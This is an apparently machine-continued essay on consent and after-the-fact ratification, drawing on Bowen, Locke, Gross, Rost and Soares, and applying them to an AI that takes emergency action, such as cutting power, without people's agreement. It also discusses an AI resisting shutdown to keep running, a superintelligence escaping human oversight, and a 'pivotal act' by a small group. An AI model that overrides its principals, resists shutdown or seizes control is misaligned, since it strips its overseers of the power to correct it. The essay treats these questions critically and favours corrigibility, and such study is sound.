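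Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with humanitarian wars, in which one country uses force to rescue people in another. Some of those people may not want the rescue. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, argues that their refusal matters but is not always decisive.

On Bowen's account, a person who refuses keeps her right not to have the rescuer put her at risk. Her refusal also means the rescuer cannot cite the benefit to her as a reason to act, an idea Bowen takes from the philosopher Jonathan Parry. The rescuer must then justify the rescue by the good it does for the people who want it, and count the risk to the others against it.

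Bowen imagines an attacker who is about to paralyse five people, and a rescuer who can stop him only by killing him. Three of the five refuse the rescue because it might kill them too. If that risk is trivial, Bowen thinks the rescuer may go ahead, since the other two have a strong claim to her help. If the rescue gives each of the five a 10% risk of death, Bowen thinks she may not. In another case, the rescue would paralyse a bystander, and four of the five refuse it for his sake. Saving five people might justify paralysing him, but the rescuer may now count only the person who didn't refuse, and she may not paralyse one person to save one other. These cases show how refusals affect what the rescuer may do, but they don't establish how much weight refusals carry, because Bowen stipulates most of the limits rather than deriving them.

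Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman disagree and argue that dissenters should not be able to block the rescue of a whole group. They imagine that the American Confederacy had won its independence and kept slavery. If a rescue needed majority consent, the North could have invaded to end slavery only if most of the slaves welcomed it. Altman and Wellman find this implausible, and think that stopping serious human rights violations matters more than what the majority prefers. Jeff McMahan and Helen Frowe also deny that a rescue requires consent. Philosophers who hold this view can still treat a refusal as evidence, because the people living through a crisis often understand its dangers better than outsiders do.

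Bowen replies that people can agree about every fact and still disagree about the rescue. One family may prefer a stable life under a tyrant to a war that could destroy their home, while their neighbours would accept the danger to be free. An outsider who ignores the family's preference is deciding for them how much risk to take, rather than correcting a mistake about the risks.

The slavery example is a strong objection to majority rule, but Bowen does not defend that. His account can give great weight to a slave who wants freedom, even if most of the others refuse. It seems a better guide for an AI than a simple vote because it depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose.

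Bowen also thinks refusals should affect how rescuers fight. Suppose 80% of the persecuted civilians, mostly in the cities, welcome a war, and 20%, mostly in the mountains, refuse. Pilots who fly high are safer but bomb less accurately. Bowen argues that they must fly lower over the mountains, at the height they would choose over a neutral country. A grid AI could similarly try to spare districts that had objected to emergency power cuts. But every district would then object. Bowen recognises this incentive but doubts that rescuers may disregard a refusal because of the motive behind it. Honouring such refusals may be tolerable in a war, but it would make rationing electricity impossible.

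All of this requires the rescuers to know before they act who refuses. If the pilots learn a month later that the people in the mountains objected, they can no longer fly lower. Bowen's account therefore gives a reason to ask people in advance about the kinds of emergency an AI might face, but offers little support for a vote afterward.

### People who cannot answer

Only survivors can vote after an emergency, just as only survivors could answer the surveys about emergency trials. Bowen points out that many of the people a humanitarian war is meant to help will not survive it. In the blackout, a man who depends on an electric ventilator at home might die. If the AI had let the whole network fail, other people would have died instead. In either case, the people who died because of the AI's choice could not vote on it.

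People not yet born raise a different problem because they can neither consent nor refuse. For this reason, Gunderson thinks it is confused to object that they have not consented to genetic changes that parents would pass on to all their descendants. Søren Holm, whom he cites, adds that parents already make far-reaching choices for their descendants, such as which country to live in. It would be absurd to leave a child with a devastating genetic disease because she had not agreed in advance to its prevention.

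Predicting what future people will approve of is not much better. Technology and political argument will change what they value, and that technology may include the thing we want them to judge. Gunderson also denies that we can presume their consent to things that are useful whatever a person wants, such as a better memory. As the philosopher Jürgen Habermas observed, a good memory can be a curse for someone who needs to forget things.

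A large enough action also changes who is born. If a blackout or a war changes when couples meet and have children, many people a hundred years later will owe their existence to it. They may be glad it happened, but they can't say it made them better off than they would otherwise have been. Bowen mentions this difficulty about wars but sets it aside.

Gunderson proposes instead to protect future people's ability to reason about right and wrong and to act on their conclusions. A genetic change that deadened empathy would fail this test, whatever its other benefits. The same test can apply to an AI's actions. An action that later generations can examine and reverse is easier to defend than one that settles the matter for them, even if we expect them to be pleased with the result.

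### Officials who break the law and own up

Political theorists have long debated whether a ruler may break the law in an emergency and rely on the public to accept it afterward. Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15* reproduces the English philosopher John Locke's classic defence of this power, published around 1690. Locke called it prerogative and argued that rulers need it because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. In his view, a ruler must sometimes act for the public good without legal authority, or even against the law, for example by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

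Locke thought that the people permit prerogative by going along with it when the ruler uses it for their good. But people rarely question a wise ruler, and worse successors then claim the same freedom as a right. He quotes a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been "most dangerous to the liberties of their people". An AI with an excellent record would be dangerous in the same way, since people would stop checking its decisions and might leave the same powers to its replacement. If a ruler abuses prerogative, Locke says, there is "no judge on earth", and the people can only appeal to Heaven, which in practice means revolt.

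After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) proposed a stricter arrangement, the "extra-legal measures" model. Under this model, an official may have to break the law for the public good in an extreme emergency. She must then openly admit what she did and give her reasons, and the public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify her action. Until then she risks lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of her job. Her victims may still receive compensation even if the public ratifies what she did.

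Locke relied on the people's general and unspoken acceptance, whereas Gross requires them to approve a particular act explicitly. A legislature can do this through an act of indemnity, a law that protects officials from liability for what they have already done. Voters can also do it by re-electing the official, and a president can do it by pardoning her. Gross does not think ratification always makes the act legal. It may only excuse the person who did it.

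One of his examples is Captain George Little of the United States Navy, who seized a Danish ship on its way from a French port during hostilities with France. President Adams's orders covered such ships, but Congress had authorised seizing only ships going to French ports. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages. Congress repaid him in 1807, but until then he could not be sure that it would. A judge fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for defying a court in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to return the money.

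Gross thinks this uncertainty will deter officials from breaking the law just because it is convenient. He also fears that special powers written into law tend to outlast the emergency. If an official instead breaks the law and admits it, the law stays the same, and the next official has to take the same risk.

David Dyzenhaus, another legal scholar, doubts that the uncertainty would last. In *Constitution of Law*, he argues that officials who follow Gross's model will come to expect an act of indemnity, and will usually get one. If so, forgiving them afterward is not very different from giving them permission beforehand to do whatever they like. He prefers legislation that lets judges supervise what officials do in an emergency. In *The compulsion of legality* (2009), he warns that if we give up governing through law, we must either disguise raw power as legality or accept that law does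 not ultimately constrain the sovereign.

McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, raises two further objections. First, Gross describes the official's practical aim as the greatest good of the greatest number, which can justify placing the whole burden on a minority. Second, later ratification weakens a victim's victory in court. If a man proves that the police unlawfully detained him and the legislature then excuses them, he may keep his damages but lose the public recognition that the state wronged him. McCardle would instead let the government depart from ordinary legislation only if a court found that it had kept to fundamental constitutional principles.

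Gross himself supplies some evidence for Dyzenhaus's objection. American courts can hold federal officials personally liable for violating constitutional rights, but he concedes that the government now pays the damages for them almost automatically. He also accepts that nothing in his model prevents the public from ratifying an atrocity. He answers that if people no longer care about liberty, no other model will save them. That may be true, but it gives little reassurance to a minority whose liberty the majority has never cared about.

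### Can the public punish a powerful AI?

Gross and his critics disagree about whether the public or the courts should judge the official, but they all assume that someone can judge him. Captain Little could not stop the court from ruling against him, and he had money he could lose in damages.

An AI has no money or career to lose, so the threat that restrained Little does not restrain it. People could threaten to shut it down, but an AI that responds to this threat because it wants to keep running also has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Safety researchers would rather build corrigible systems, which let people correct them or turn them off. Such a system would accept the public's verdict without fearing it. People therefore have to feel the fear that Gross relies on, such as the executives who decided to give the AI control of the grid. They would need to know beforehand that they will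 be personally liable if the public condemns what the AI does.

Penalties on executives may be enough while courts can control the companies and the companies can control their systems. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what happens if they no longer can. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can monitor a central bank because, with some help, they can understand what it does and replace the people who run it. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

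Rost sets six tests for giving such an AI authority and finds it fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might help with two of these failures, which concern limiting the AI's powers and keeping the institutions working under stress. He thinks the other two need new theory, because citizens could not follow the reasons for the AI's decisions and would live under a power that could interfere with them at will. Rost follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in counting this as domination even if the AI never uses the power. He also warns that the usual safeguards could fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI.

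These failures would also make ratification nearly worthless. People might not understand what they were approving, and if the AI ran their electricity, they might be afraid to condemn it. If the AI could ignore a rejection, approval would not give it any authority it needed. A good record does not solve this problem. Rost cites David Estlund's point that knowing best does not give someone authority over others. People can be grateful for an AI's help without granting it that authority.

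### The case for acting without agreement

The best argument for acting anyway is that a catastrophe might leave nobody to give or refuse consent. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, made this argument in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity and that a small group may need to prevent this by taking a drastic step that he and others call a "pivotal act".

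Soares would prefer a competent worldwide effort. Since there isn't one, he says, the task falls to whoever is in a position to act, and he doubts that a committee would do it well. But he also thinks it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. The group should end the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. Imposing its own values would be a mistake, he argues, just as it would have been for the ancient Romans to fix their morals in place for ever.

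This is a better argument than predicting that people will be grateful, because extinction would end everyone's choices and a limited act to prevent it would keep later choices open. It also fits Gunderson's idea that we should protect future people's ability to judge for themselves.

The weak point is relying on the group to hand power back. Soares acknowledges the temptation to keep it but is fairly optimistic, partly because the serious researchers he knows are trying to avoid imposing their own values. But those researchers do not yet have the power. Under Gross's model, the group would have to admit what it had done and accept punishment if the public condemned it. Having just taken control of the world's most powerful technology, it could refuse. The same group would also have decided that there was an emergency.

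One reader replied to Soares that planning for a pivotal act is itself dangerous, and that it is too early to dismiss agreement between states. Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed it in 1972. New START, a nuclear arms treaty, took about two years. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that the dangerous period might last only one to five years, too short for a decades-long effort to build new institutions. Both may be right, since a two-year treaty process could still finish in time if governments start early enough. Anyone able to plan a pivotal act years ahead could also use that time to seek agreement.

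### Does building superintelligence need humanity's consent?

Other people who fear a catastrophe conclude the opposite, that nobody should build superintelligence without the public's agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement to this effect that Rost says has more than 133,000 signatories. *The perpetual technological cage* quotes the statement's two conditions: a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Some researchers Rost cites go further, arguing that developing superintelligence is impermissible without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole.

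The two conditions address different worries, one about safety and the other about democracy. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that nobody should build it until this risk, and the risk of losing control over the future, are very low. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of praising democracy while they impose dangerous technology on people who have not agreed to it. Even a perfect scientific consensus would not answer the complaint about democracy. Scientists might establish that the risk of disaster was 1%, but how much risk to accept, and for which benefits, is the kind of question on which Bowen thinks people can reasonably differ.

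Approval afterward is no use with superintelligence. If it killed everyone, nobody could object, and if it did not, the people asked would be living in a world it had already changed.

People do not consent to the dangers of an AI company's work just by using its products. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has not agreed to let its maker build something that might kill her, and a person who has never used one would face the same danger. The telegraph, which was introduced without a vote, is a poor precedent because it could not have wiped out humanity. When governments faced weapons that threatened enormous numbers of people, they negotiated treaties.

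A harder objection is that humanity can't consent the way a patient does. If 90% of the world's roughly eight billion people agreed, about 800 million would not have agreed. Young children can't give valid consent. Requiring unanimity would give every adult on Earth a veto. Requiring only "strong public buy-in" avoids this, but leaves open how much support is enough and whether one country may decide for its neighbours.

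Bowen's account, though about war, suggests a way to judge the matter without choosing a percentage. The developers would have to show that the benefits to willing people were great enough to justify endangering the unwilling. They could not count the medicines or wealth that the unwilling might receive. If hundreds of millions of unwilling people were put at risk of death, the developers would find it very hard to justify their action unless the risk were tiny.

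Waiting also harms people who have not consented to it. For someone with a fatal disease that a superintelligence might have cured, the delay is irreversible. This is a good reason to seek public agreement quickly and to keep developing safer AI for medicine in the meantime. It is a weaker reason to go ahead without agreement, because a population that waits can still decide to build superintelligence later.
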